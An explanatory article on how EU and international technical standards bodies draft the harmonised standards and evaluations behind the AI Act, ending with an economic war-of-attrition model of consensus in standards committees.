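# How consensus procedures in technical standards bodies shape which AI safety evaluations become mandatory

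## How a technical standard becomes a legal requirement in practice

Technical standards bodies are organisations in which companies, public authorities, researchers and consumer groups write shared specifications for products, processes and tests. They work by consensus, which means that a draft goes forward once no important interest maintains a serious objection to it. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets only broad requirements for high-risk AI systems. Much of the technical detail, including how companies are to test their systems, comes from standards. The people who agree on the text of a standard therefore decide much of what a company must do before it sells a high-risk system in the EU.

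### Standards and the bodies that write them

A standard is not legally binding on its own. The EU's law on standardisation (European Union, 2024, consolidated text) defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised body has adopted for repeated or continuous use and "with which compliance is not compulsory". A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has requested to support an EU law.

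The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) grew out of a 1946 conference in London, where delegates from 25 countries drafted its statutes. *Resilience in Technical Standardization* (Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz, 2023) describes a federation of national standards bodies, with one body and one vote per country. Some are public, others private or mixed. By 2020 ISO had produced 22,913 standards and similar documents. Under treaty law, members of the World Trade Organization must generally base their technical regulations on international standards, such as ISO's, where these exist.

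The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develops international standards for electrical and electronic technology. ISO and IEC share a committee for information technology, JTC 1. The American National Standards Institute in New York holds its secretariat (ISO/IEC, 2024). JTC 1's subcommittee SC 42 writes international AI standards.

CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and their members are also national standards bodies. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, which writes the standards for the AI Act. Experts join through their national standards body. The committee's secretariat counted participants from more than 20 countries, including large and small businesses, researchers, consumer groups and other non-governmental organisations, in slides in the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). CEN and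 CENELEC members must give a finished European standard the status of a national standard without changing it, according to the cover of a draft standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

Under the Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN, a European committee can refer to an international standard or adopt it whole. The European Commission prefers this when the international text fits the law. ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's 2023 standard for AI management systems, did not fit because its goals and definitions differ from those of the quality management system that the AI Act requires. The Commission therefore asked for a new European standard, which became EN 18286, the first written for the Act.

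### Evaluations, and what the Act requires of them

An evaluation is a structured test of an AI system. Testers run the system on a chosen set of inputs or tasks, score the results by a stated metric, and often compare the score with a required threshold. They may test accuracy (how often the output is right), robustness (whether performance holds up when inputs are noisy or unusual), bias (whether the system serves some groups worse than others) or security (whether an attacker can corrupt the training data or craft inputs that cause mistakes). Other evaluations look for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network.

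Dangerous-capability tests mostly concern general-purpose models, the large models on which companies build many products. Article 40 of the Act allows harmonised standards for these models too, but the European Commission describes the standards now being prepared as specific to high-risk systems. Providers of general-purpose models have a voluntary code of practice instead. Such codes carry less legal weight than harmonised standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law of July 2026, notes that they give no presumption of conformity, the legal benefit that makes harmonised standards attractive.

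The EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, that must have an outside assessment under certain EU safety laws, such as a medical device. The second is when the system serves a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification, hiring or law enforcement, unless it poses no significant risk of harm. Eight articles contain the main technical and organisational duties of the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an edition of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out these articles with the 2026 changes.

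| Article | What the provider must do | Open wording |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify, estimate and reduce risks throughout the system's life; test it before sale | Remaining risk "judged to be acceptable" |
| 10, data | Manage training, validation and test data; examine them for bias and gaps | "sufficiently representative" |
| 11, documentation | Keep a technical file that demonstrates compliance | "clear and comprehensive form" |
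| 12, logs | Build in automatic recording of events | Traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" |
| 13, information | Give users instructions, including the accuracy they can expect | "sufficiently transparent" |
| 14, human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | Measures "commensurate with the risks" |
| 15, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Reach and maintain an adequate level of each; declare accuracy levels and metrics | "appropriate level" |
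| 17, quality management | Run a documented system that includes test procedures and their frequency | "proportionate to the size" of the provider |

These phrases are hard to apply without further technical content. For example, a company that sells a program for ranking job applicants may have to show an appropriate level of accuracy. It first has to define a correct ranking, perhaps as one that agrees with experienced recruiters or one that predicts the later performance of the people hired. Then it needs test data and a metric. Suppose the program is right about 900 of 1,000 applicants, or 90 per cent. It could be right about 752 of 800 applicants from one group (94 per cent) but only 148 of 200 from another (74 per cent). Whether the program passes depends on whether the test uses the average or the result for the worse-served group, and on the pass mark someone has chosen.

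The EU AI Act leaves those choices open. Article 15 sets no figure for accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity, but it obliges the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Under Article 9, providers must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. One such threshold might be an error rate below 5 per cent, established with a stated degree of statistical confidence. The article does not specify who defines the threshold, so without a standard the provider must define it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in the provisions on both subjects.

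### From the Commission's request to the presumption of conformity

The legal process begins when the Commission issues a standardisation request, a formal order listing the standards it wants and their deadlines. Article 40 of the AI Act requires the Commission to request standards covering all the technical requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission issued its first AI request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and replaced it with a revised one in 2025. The requested standards cover subjects ranging from risk management to cybersecurity.

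JTC 21, a committee of private parties and national delegates, then drafts the standards in working groups of experts. Officials of the European Commission, which will eventually review the drafts, attend the meetings as "European Counsellors". According to the Commission, they do not write the text but watch for departures from the Act and try to catch quality problems early. The JTC 21 secretariat says the Commission's AI Office continuously assesses whether the drafts meet the request.

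Once a draft is mature, it goes to the national standards bodies for public enquiry, where anyone with an interest can comment through their country's body. The draft on AI risk management reached this stage in May 2026. The committee works through the comments, and the national members vote on the text. If they approve it, CEN and CENELEC publish it as a European standard.

A published standard gains legal effect only after the Commission reviews it against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes its reference in the Official Journal of the European Union. This step, called citation, starts the presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that anyone who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

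EN 18286, on quality management, is the first standard to complete the whole process. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its entry into force as a cited standard to 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) had already described it on 30 July as the first harmonised European standard for the AI Act. That was correct, since a European standard is harmonised if it is adopted in response to a Commission request. But a company that followed it in August or September could not claim a presumption of conformity, because its citation had not yet taken effect.

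The presumption also applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 40*). Each standard has an Annex ZA that matches its clauses to articles of the Act. EN 18286 mainly covers Article 17, so a provider that follows it still has to show in some other way that its system is accurate enough for Article 15.

There is some legal doubt about whether the presumption covers even Article 17. Article 40(1) applies the presumption to Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 17 is in Section 3. In *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, the law firm CMS nevertheless expected the standard to give a presumption for the essential requirements it covers. The 2026 amendments also suggest that the presumption can extend to Article 17, because they order further standards to support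 a presumption for Sections 2 and 3 together.

### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

A provider may ignore a cited standard and comply by other means. Article 17 expressly allows this, but a provider that does not apply the relevant harmonised standards in full must include in its quality management system the means by which it will meet the requirements instead. Under Article 16, a provider must demonstrate that its system conforms whenever a national authority makes a reasoned request. If the provider has followed a cited standard, the presumption of conformity puts the burden on the authority to disprove conformity, as the European Commission explains. Otherwise the provider carries the burden.

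The maker of the hiring program must then argue from the text of the Act alone that its own metric, test data and pass mark establish an "appropriate" level of accuracy, before an authority that may disagree. A company that used a standard can point to the clauses it followed. Most companies will probably prefer to rely on a standard, and in this sense a voluntary standard becomes mandatory in practice. The pressure is economic and evidential, and it has limits, since an authority can rebut the presumption and a well-resourced company can defend a different test.

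The pressure is greater where the choice of standard also decides who checks the system before sale. The Act provides for two procedures. In the first, internal control, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* lists the steps: the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, assesses its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and checks its design and development process. In the second, the assessment is done by a notified body, an organisation that national authorities have designated for this purpose. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and keeps the quality system under surveillance afterwards.

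The procedure depends on the kind of system. The European Commission's *Article 43* contains the rules for the uses listed in Annex III, and the July 2026 amendments contain the current rule for products.

| Kind of system | Provider applies the cited standards in full | Provider does not, or none exist |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems (Annex III, point 1) | Provider chooses internal control or a notified body | A notified body must assess the system |
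| Other listed uses, such as hiring (Annex III, points 2 to 8) | Internal control | Internal control |
| Products under the safety laws in Annex I, Section A | The product law decides; self-assessment stays open where that law offers it | The provider loses any self-assessment option that depends on standards |

For biometric systems and some products, a company that follows the standards can avoid an outside assessment. Common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself, may take the place of these standards. As long as neither standards nor common specifications exist, every provider of a listed biometric system has to be assessed by a notified body.

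For hiring and most other listed uses, providers check their own systems whether or not they follow the standard, so their only incentive to follow it is that doing so shifts the burden of proof. The standard's content may matter more for these uses, because no outsider examines the system before it reaches the market. If the standard requires only a weak test, the provider can run that test itself and still be presumed to comply with the law. The high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for products.

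### What consensus means

Consensus has a narrower meaning in standards work than in ordinary speech. Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, gives the definition that ISO and IEC share: "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues". Opposition counts only if it comes from an important part of the interests concerned. The process must also seek to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments.

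Each qualifier in that definition excludes some objections. An expert who objects once and then drops the matter has not sustained the opposition. A dispute over wording is not substantial, and a participant who represents nobody else may not count as an important interest. A note to the definition adds that consensus "need not imply unanimity".

In a committee of thirty, a unanimity rule would let a single member block any text, and a simple majority rule would let sixteen members impose one on the other fourteen. Under consensus, twenty-nine members may go ahead over one isolated objector, but twenty-five may have to keep negotiating if the other five represent all the consumer organisations or all the manufacturers of the technology in question. Somebody therefore has to judge how serious an objection is and how important the interest behind it is.

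National members vote by ballot, but they must still seek agreement. In their common procedural rules, ISO and IEC call consensus a necessary condition and state that it "requires the resolution of substantial objections". ISO (2020) explains in a guide for its experts that, at the committee stage of an international standard, members can receive successive drafts until they agree on the technical content. An important interest can therefore delay a text by refusing to give way, even with far fewer supporters than it would need to win a vote. Each extra round takes up its own time as well as its opponents' time.

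## Which evaluations the committees were asked to standardise

Most of JTC 21's agenda comes from the European Commission, whose standardisation request names the subjects and outlines what each standard must contain. The committee divides these subjects into projects, called work items, and decides for each one whether to start from an international text. If nobody requests an evaluation and no work item covers it, it will not enter a harmonised standard, however good the technical case for it.

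### The two requests

The Commission issued its first AI request, M/593, in May 2023. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced it with M/613. The Commission wanted the wording to match the final Act, and CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays in September 2024. M/613 covered the same subjects. CEN and CENELEC could have declined it, in which case M/593 would have remained in force.

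M/613 covers ten areas: risk management, the governance and quality of datasets, logging, transparency towards users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management (including monitoring after sale) and conformity assessment. Together the standards must cover Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, the quality management duties in Article 17 and the assessment procedures in Article 43.

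The request does not list bias among its ten subjects. It covers bias indirectly through Article 10, which obliges providers to examine their data for it, and JTC 21 has opened a separate project on the subject. But Article 10 concerns the data used to build and test a system. The hiring program that was correct for 94 per cent of one group and 74 per cent of another may have unequal results for reasons other than its data. The request therefore gives a firmer basis for checking datasets than for limiting unequal error rates.

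The sources give conflicting deadlines. Slides by JTC 21's secretariat, published by the Council of the EU, give April 2025 as the deadline under M/593 and August 2026 as the new one. But the text of M/613, signed on 23 June 2025, sets a deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later, for both the standards and the final report. The decision expires on 28 February 2027. CEN and CENELEC missed both 2025 deadlines.

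### What the request requires of the tests

The technical conditions in Annex II of M/613 call for specifications that are "technology-based, process-based or methodology-based" and detailed enough to ensure compliance with the Act. "Where applicable", the standards must include testing procedures and objectively verifiable criteria. This wording allows both process requirements, such as a duty to choose and document a suitable test, and performance thresholds, which set the result a system must reach.

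The standards must also reflect the state of the art. Annex II defines this as a stage of technical capability that the field accepts as good practice, which need not include experimental research. Many evaluation methods for AI are recent, so a committee member who opposes a demanding new test can argue that it is not yet accepted practice, and its supporters have to show that it is.

The Commission's instructions are most detailed on accuracy, which it defines as a system's ability to perform the task for which it was designed. It warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy, which is only one possible metric. A standard must ensure an appropriate level of accuracy and require providers to select metrics, declare them and the levels reached, and measure and validate both reliably. It must also, "where justified", set metrics and suitably defined levels for particular kinds of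 system.

The words "where justified" in the request let a divided committee finish the standard without settling the hardest question, which is how to measure the accuracy of the hiring program's ranking of job applicants. If the experts agree on a measure, they can write the metric and a level into the standard. If they cannot agree, they can say that a specific metric is not justified and leave the provider to select one. The text would still need to ensure an "appropriate level" of accuracy, and the Commission could object that it does not.

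For robustness, the Commission asks only for specifications that cover every element of Article 15(4). That paragraph of the Act concerns resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and feedback loops in systems that keep learning after sale. The instruction for cybersecurity is similar, but the law lists attacks to be addressed, whereas the committee working on robustness had no such list to start from. The attacks named in Article 15(5) include data poisoning (corrupting the training data) and adversarial examples (inputs designed to cause a mistake). JTC 21's cybersecurity draft, which iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* reproduces in part, has a group of clauses for each kind of attack.

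*Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness assessment under the Act, explains why a list of tests would be hard to write. A test of robustness has to specify which aspect of performance should stay stable, which disturbances the system must withstand, and where it will operate. A medical scanner may need to cope with a different brand of sensor, and a hiring program with an unusual CV format. No single test covers both of these robustness problems.

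In Annex II, the Commission accepts that standards cannot consider every intended purpose, but says they must at least cover "a range of technical solutions and options" from which a manufacturer can choose. According to *Lost in Vagueness*, the planned standards do not yet offer that level of detail because they are written to apply across all sectors. The paper proposes several layers of standards, with the more specific ones tied to particular uses, data and models. Even a full set of tests would leave the provider some choice unless the standard also specified when each test applies.

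### How a subject becomes a project

A new work item starts as a proposal with a title and a scope. In SC 42, under the common rules of ISO and IEC, two-thirds of the participating national members that vote must support the proposal, and at least five of them must commit to working on it actively. A proposal with enough votes can therefore still fail if too few countries have experts available.

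In the European system, the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise the committees, control which proposals enter the work programme. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that on 30 September 2025 the boards postponed registering every AI proposal not directly linked to the Commission's request. The boards acknowledged that some of these proposals met a market need. The pause lasts until the requested standards have been through public enquiry and, in practice, until the working group responsible has dealt with the comments.

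The freeze concentrates scarce experts on the standards that companies need for the Act, which is a good reason for it. But it also strengthens the Commission's control over the agenda. A country that wanted a new project on tests for AI agents, for example, would have to fit the subject into a requested standard or wait, even if it had enough supporters to begin.

Splitting or combining work items also affects which evaluations are standardised first. StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*, shows that JTC 21 originally assigned five of the ten areas to one "trustworthiness framework". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the framework had two parts by January 2026. Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness.

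The committee divided it further during 2026. In March, *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026*, an entry from the Serbian standards institute (ISS), listed a single Part 3 on transparency and human oversight. By July these were separate parts, and Part 2 had become the one on transparency. Part 2 had previously covered accuracy and robustness, and ISS's comment period on that version, *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025*, closed in January. *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German standards institute's (DIN) entry for Part 2, still has the old title above an abstract about transparency.

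Accuracy and robustness became Parts 4 and 5. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry for accuracy gives 4 August 2026 as the project's start date, and DIN gives the same date for robustness. Experts had already been working on both subjects, so the date marks a new administrative start. Splitting the work into parts allowed logging to go to public enquiry in May without waiting for agreement on accuracy metrics or robustness tests.

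The table lists the main projects that serve the request and the latest stage recorded for each by December 2026. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard. For entries marked "in drafting", the stage comes from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list that Luxembourg's standards authorities published in July.

| Project | Subject | Article served | Latest stage on record |
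|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Published July 2026; citation effective 14 October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Sent to public enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | In drafting, July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | 10 | In drafting, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Sent to public enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | Draft listed in Germany, edition dated January 2027 |
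| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | German public enquiry closed on 7 October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | 15(3) | Separate project since August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | 15(4) | Separate project since August 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15(5) | Sent to public enquiry on 7 May 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 | In drafting, July 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluation of computer vision | 15, in support | In drafting, July 2026 |
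| ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluation of language processing | 15, in support | In drafting at SC 42, July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging methods | 12, in support | In drafting at SC 42, July 2026 |

The only standard with legal effect covers how a company organises its work. Standards for accuracy and robustness, which could most directly set a pass mark for a system, are among the furthest behind. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry, the accuracy standard will contain "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" and will not be specific to any sector. Part 4 itself is therefore unlikely to set a threshold for hiring tools. The supporting standards are narrower, but they are organised by technical task, such as image recognition, rather than by the uses that make a system high-risk.

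For some of the most delayed drafts, the text sent to enquiry may also be the text that acquires legal effect. In October 2025 the Technical Boards allowed direct publication after a positive enquiry, without the usual formal vote. When a draft is published this way, JTC 21 deals with the comments in the next version of the standard, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The first edition could therefore lack a test even if someone pointed out its absence during the enquiry.

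### International or European text

For each project, JTC 21 can write its own text or adopt one from SC 42. In July 2026, Portail Qualité counted 44 published SC 42 standards and 48 in development, compared with 18 and 35 for JTC 21. Under the Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN, and the Frankfurt Agreement between IEC and CENELEC, one side can lead the drafting while international and European members vote on the same text in parallel. This avoids duplicate work and gives companies one standard for several markets, but European members then have to agree on the text with countries that are not bound by the AI Act.

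M/613 allows harmonised standards to use ISO or IEC texts in whole or in part, but only if these are compatible with the Act's definitions, objectives and obligations, and with EU values. JTC 21 had already adopted SC 42 documents that serve as background, such as a technical report on bias (AI Standards Hub, *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023*). Technical reports contain information rather than requirements, so a mismatch with the law does little damage.

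The logging standard combines the two approaches. iTeh Standards' draft *prEN 18229-1* incorporates an SC 42 text, ISO/IEC 24970, into its requirements by reference. JTC 21 added the Act's additional requirements, including special records for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. It had to write some European text because, under Annex II, a clause that only refers to another standard cannot claim to cover the legal requirements addressed there.

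The committee did not use the finished international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for quality management. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the final Act. JTC 21 approved a new European project that October, and the draft was in public enquiry from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026.

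Management-system standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A company can therefore run an orderly management system around its own objectives and still sell a product that harms people. Smith explains that "quality" in EN 18286 means compliance with the provider's obligations under the Act, which surprises many readers who know other quality standards.

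ISO/IEC 42001 also lets an organisation select from a list of controls (safeguards and procedures), whereas a harmonised standard, according to Smith, is not allowed to leave such choices to the provider. In a July 2026 presentation, the British Standards Institution (BSI, 2026) compared the standards with Article 17 and found that neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor ISO 9001, the general quality standard, provides the compliance strategy that the article requires.

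The new text took about 26 months from the AI Office's judgment to publication. Companies that already followed ISO/IEC 42001 also have a second standard to apply, although the drafters added notes and annexes that show how the two correspond. JTC 21 would have needed time to adopt the international standard too, so the added delay was shorter than 26 months. Adoption would also have achieved little if the Commission had then refused to cite the standard. The European text follows Article 17, and its citation took effect three months after publication. For a company that wants the presumption of conformity, having a cited standard that follows Article 17 probably outweighs the delay.

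### What lies outside the request

JTC 21 also has projects that the Commission did not request, such as one on the environmental impact of AI and a published standard on the competence of AI ethicists. These can become European standards, but they give no presumption of conformity with the Act.

AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools, are partly covered. Nannini and colleagues note that neither the Act nor the drafts treat "agent" as a legal category. An agent that screens job applicants is a high-risk system like any other hiring tool, and the risk management draft requires providers to consider its level of autonomy. But they also find that recent surveys of attacks on agents appeared too late for the cybersecurity working documents of January 2026. A test can therefore fall within the request but be left out of the standard because the research came after the drafting.

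The largest omission from M/613 is general-purpose models. Nannini and colleagues explain that when an agent is built on another company's model, the provider of the high-risk system has one set of duties and the provider of the model has another. M/613 covers only the system, so it excludes tests for dangerous capabilities, which concern the model.

Article 55 of the Act governs these tests and applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. This class includes models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations and others that the Commission designates. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. They must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. The article does not specify the protocols. Providers can use the General-Purpose AI Code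 of Practice, published in July 2025, to show how they comply.

Unlike a standard, the Code was drafted by independent experts whom the AI Office appointed to chair the work. Around a thousand participants, including model providers, researchers and civil society groups, could comment on successive versions, but the chairs decided what to change. No national standards body voted, and no rule required the chairs to resolve sustained opposition from an important interest. The drafting took less than a year, whereas EN 18286, the fastest of the requested standards, took 21 months from the approval of its work item to publication.

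Under this procedure, no participant could hold up the text by refusing to agree, but a provider could still refuse to sign the finished Code, as Meta did in July 2025. The drafters therefore had to consider what the large developers would accept, even without a formal duty to reach consensus. An objector in JTC 21 can delay a standard for everyone, whereas a company that rejects the Code mainly affects itself, because it must then show the Commission by other means that it meets Article 55.

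The public could also follow the Code's drafting more easily, because the AI Office published the interim drafts. JTC 21's working drafts are confidential until public enquiry. A complainant told the European Ombudsman, who examines maladministration in the EU institutions, that the public cannot see the agendas and minutes of the committee and its working groups, or who belongs to them. On 27 November, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

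The Code was drafted quickly and openly, and its drafters did not need consensus, but they still left some general phrases for others to interpret. Commitment 8, for example, requires providers to assign responsibility for systemic risk within the company. More than a year after the Code was published, the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, issued *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which analyses the commitment's wording and offers a detailed checklist for assigning the four roles of oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

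The July 2026 amendment also changed the Code's legal position by removing the Commission's power, under the original Act, to approve a code through an implementing act and give it general validity across the EU. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes the result. In doing so, it takes the utmost account of the opinion of the AI Board, which represents the member states. Providers may demonstrate compliance by relying on a code that the Commission finds adequate, but this still does not give them a presumption of conformity.

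A harmonised standard for general-purpose AI models would give providers who follow it a presumption of conformity, and Article 55 lets them rely on the Code until such a standard exists. Neither M/593 nor M/613 requests one. The amendment obliges the Commission to make a further request, but for standards that help companies comply with the high-risk rules and EU product law together. SC 42 is preparing guidance on the risks of generative AI and a series on AI testing, which European drafters could use if the Commission asked for a standard on general-purpose models.

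## The war-of-attrition model of consensus

Once a subject is on JTC 21's agenda, the members still have to agree on a text, and an important interest group can delay it by refusing to concede. Economists call this a war of attrition, in which each side holds out until one concedes, although the delay hurts both. Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, compared a standards committee with a market in which one firm commits to a standard and hopes the others follow. They found the committee slower but more likely to reach a common standard. Klemperer and Bulow (1999), in *The Generalized War of Attrition*, extended the model to many firms and showed that, when every firm keeps losing until the group settles on a standard, each firm's choice of when to concede does not depend on what the others do.

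In the 1988 model, both sides knew everything about each other, so on average they would have done better to toss a coin at the start than to hold out. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, gave each side private knowledge of how good its own proposal is. The side with the better proposal then holds out longer, so delay helps select the better standard. Farrell and Simcoe examine when that improvement justifies the delay.

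### Two proposals and one standard

Suppose two companies on a committee each propose an accuracy test for hiring programs. One test scores a program by how often it agrees with experienced recruiters, and the other by how well it predicts the later performance of the people hired. Each company knows from trials how good its own test is but cannot prove it to the other. Damiano, Li and Suen (2011) say in *Optimal deadlines for agreements* that this is common in standards work because firms share their written proposals, but what they learned about the proposals' weaknesses during development is hard to convey and easy to hide.

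In the model, the quality of a proposal is a number q. Neither company knows the other's q, but both know the distribution F from which the two qualities are independently drawn. If one company concedes, the other's proposal becomes the standard. The winner then receives W times the quality of its proposal, and the loser receives L times that quality. Both therefore want a good standard, but W is larger than L, perhaps because the winner already has the software and test data that its method needs.

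Farrell and Simcoe measure this vested interest as v = (W − L)/L. If v = 1, the winner gets twice as much as the loser from the same standard. A company then prefers its own proposal to a somewhat better one, but it would concede at once if it knew that its rival's was more than twice as good.

Neither side receives anything until they agree, and both discount the future at a rate r. At 10 per cent a year, a standard that arrives a year late is worth about 90 per cent as much as one agreed at the start. The model allows neither compromise between the proposals nor payments from one company to the other. Standards bodies discourage such payments, partly because they could breach competition law. The payments could also encourage firms to submit weak proposals in the hope that a rival will buy them off.

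Each company has to decide how long to hold out before it concedes. When a company whose proposal has quality q is about to concede, its rival is still holding out, so the rival's proposal must be better than q. Let G(q) be the average quality of all proposals better than q. Conceding now gives the company a payoff of L × G(q), and waiting a further short time dt reduces that payoff by r × L × G(q) × dt.

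The company waits because the rival might give up first. A rival that gives up at this moment has a proposal of about the same quality q, so the company would receive Wq instead of Lq. The chance of this depends on how many proposals lie close to q. If f(q) is the density of the distribution and dq is the range of qualities that give up during dt, the chance is f(q) dq divided by 1 − F(q), the share of proposals better than q. The company concedes when the cost and the expected gain are equal:

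r L G(q) dt = (W − L) q f(q) dq / (1 − F(q))

Now let K(q) be the integral of s dF(s) over all qualities s above q. This is each quality above q, weighted by its probability and added up, and it equals G(q) × (1 − F(q)). Dividing both sides of the equation by L and rearranging gives

dt/dq = (v/r) × q f(q) / K(q)

K(q) falls at the rate q f(q) as q rises. At the bottom of the scale it equals μ, the mean quality of all proposals, and a company with the worst possible proposal concedes immediately. Adding up from there gives the time at which a company of quality q concedes, with log as the natural logarithm:

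t(q) = (v/r) × (log μ − log K(q))

The better proposal wins because t(q) rises with q. A company with a better proposal gains more from winning, but what it gets by conceding depends on the quality of the rival's proposal, not its own, so it is willing to wait longer. The committee doesn't have to judge the two tests, because the company with the worse one concedes first.

Delay is proportional to the vested interest v, so doubling v doubles the delay. A company with more to gain from winning holds out longer at every level of quality, so its rival takes correspondingly longer to be convinced. When v is close to zero, the two agree almost at once and still choose the better proposal. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2012) similarly found that conflicts over who would gain were associated with slower work at the body that writes many of the internet's standards. Limiting what a winner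 can charge for its patents is one way to lower v.

In the formula, the discount rate r does not affect the share of value lost to delay, which depends on v and the distribution of quality. More impatient companies concede sooner, but they also lose more from each month of delay, and the two effects cancel exactly. Farrell and Simcoe conclude that meeting more often is unlikely to speed up a committee whose work is mostly bargaining, unless the extra meetings noticeably raise the cost of holding out.

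### When to stop the contest and toss a coin

Suppose a neutral party can end the contest at any time by picking one of the two proposed tests at random. It knows the distribution of quality and how companies behave, but not which test is better. It can decide only how long to wait.

By time t, every company below some quality q would have conceded. If both are still holding out, both proposals are better than q, and a random choice has an expected quality of G(q). A little more waiting would raise this average, because the weakest remaining proposals would drop out, but it would also postpone the standard. The postponement costs r × G(q) × dt. The average rises by G(q) − q, the shortfall of the proposals that drop out, times the chance f(q) dq / (1 − F(q)) that a given proposal is among them. Putting in the value of dq/dt from the concession formula leaves a short rule. The neutral party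 should keep waiting as long as

G(q) > (1 + v) q

and should choose at random once G(q) no longer exceeds (1 + v)q. Early in the contest, the proposals about to drop out are much worse than the rest, so it pays to let them go. Later, all the remaining proposals are good and further sorting gains little. A higher v slows the sorting, so the neutral party should accept less of it.

Farrell and Simcoe show that a coin toss at the best moment, which they call t*, does not change when companies below the cut-off quality q* concede, even if they know the toss is coming. Since 1 + v equals W/L, the stopping rule is the same as L × G(q) > Wq. As long as this holds, the company about to concede expects more from losing than it would get from winning, because its rival's proposal is probably much better. Companies above q* prefer the coin toss to conceding, so they wait for it.

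An intervention later than t* only wastes time, because the remaining companies stop conceding and wait for it. An earlier intervention causes a flurry of concessions when its date arrives, and a neutral party who saw them would be tempted to let the contest run a little longer. Farrell and Simcoe could not establish whether a party able to commit to an earlier date would do better.

The rule also depends on how quality is distributed. With a uniform, normal or exponential distribution, there is a single time after which the neutral party should intervene. With a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of exceptional proposals, the ratio of G(q) to q is constant throughout the contest. The neutral party should then either choose immediately or never intervene, depending on whether v is large or small.

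Farrell and Simcoe read the neutral party in three ways:

- It can be a hard deadline, as when a government agency has to choose by a certain date but will accept an agreement that the industry reaches in time.
- It can be a participant with no proposal of its own, whose vote gives one side the majority it needs.
- It can be a user so large that it can bypass the committee and start the market's adoption of one proposal.

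A neutral voter or a large user is unlikely to announce a date in advance, so t* is publicly known only under the first reading. The 2025 deadlines in the Commission's AI requests were not hard in this sense, because drafting continued after they passed.

In the model, choosing between proposals at random gives companies more reason to improve them than a war of attrition does. A company benefits from improving its proposal only if that proposal wins. It wins half the time on average under either procedure, but a coin toss brings the reward sooner. In a war of attrition, improving a proposal that goes on to lose does harm, because its sponsor takes longer to concede. Farrell and Simcoe still warn that an official rule of random choice could attract poor proposals, and that firms might not adopt a standard chosen this way. They suggest letting neutral participants break deadlocks instead.

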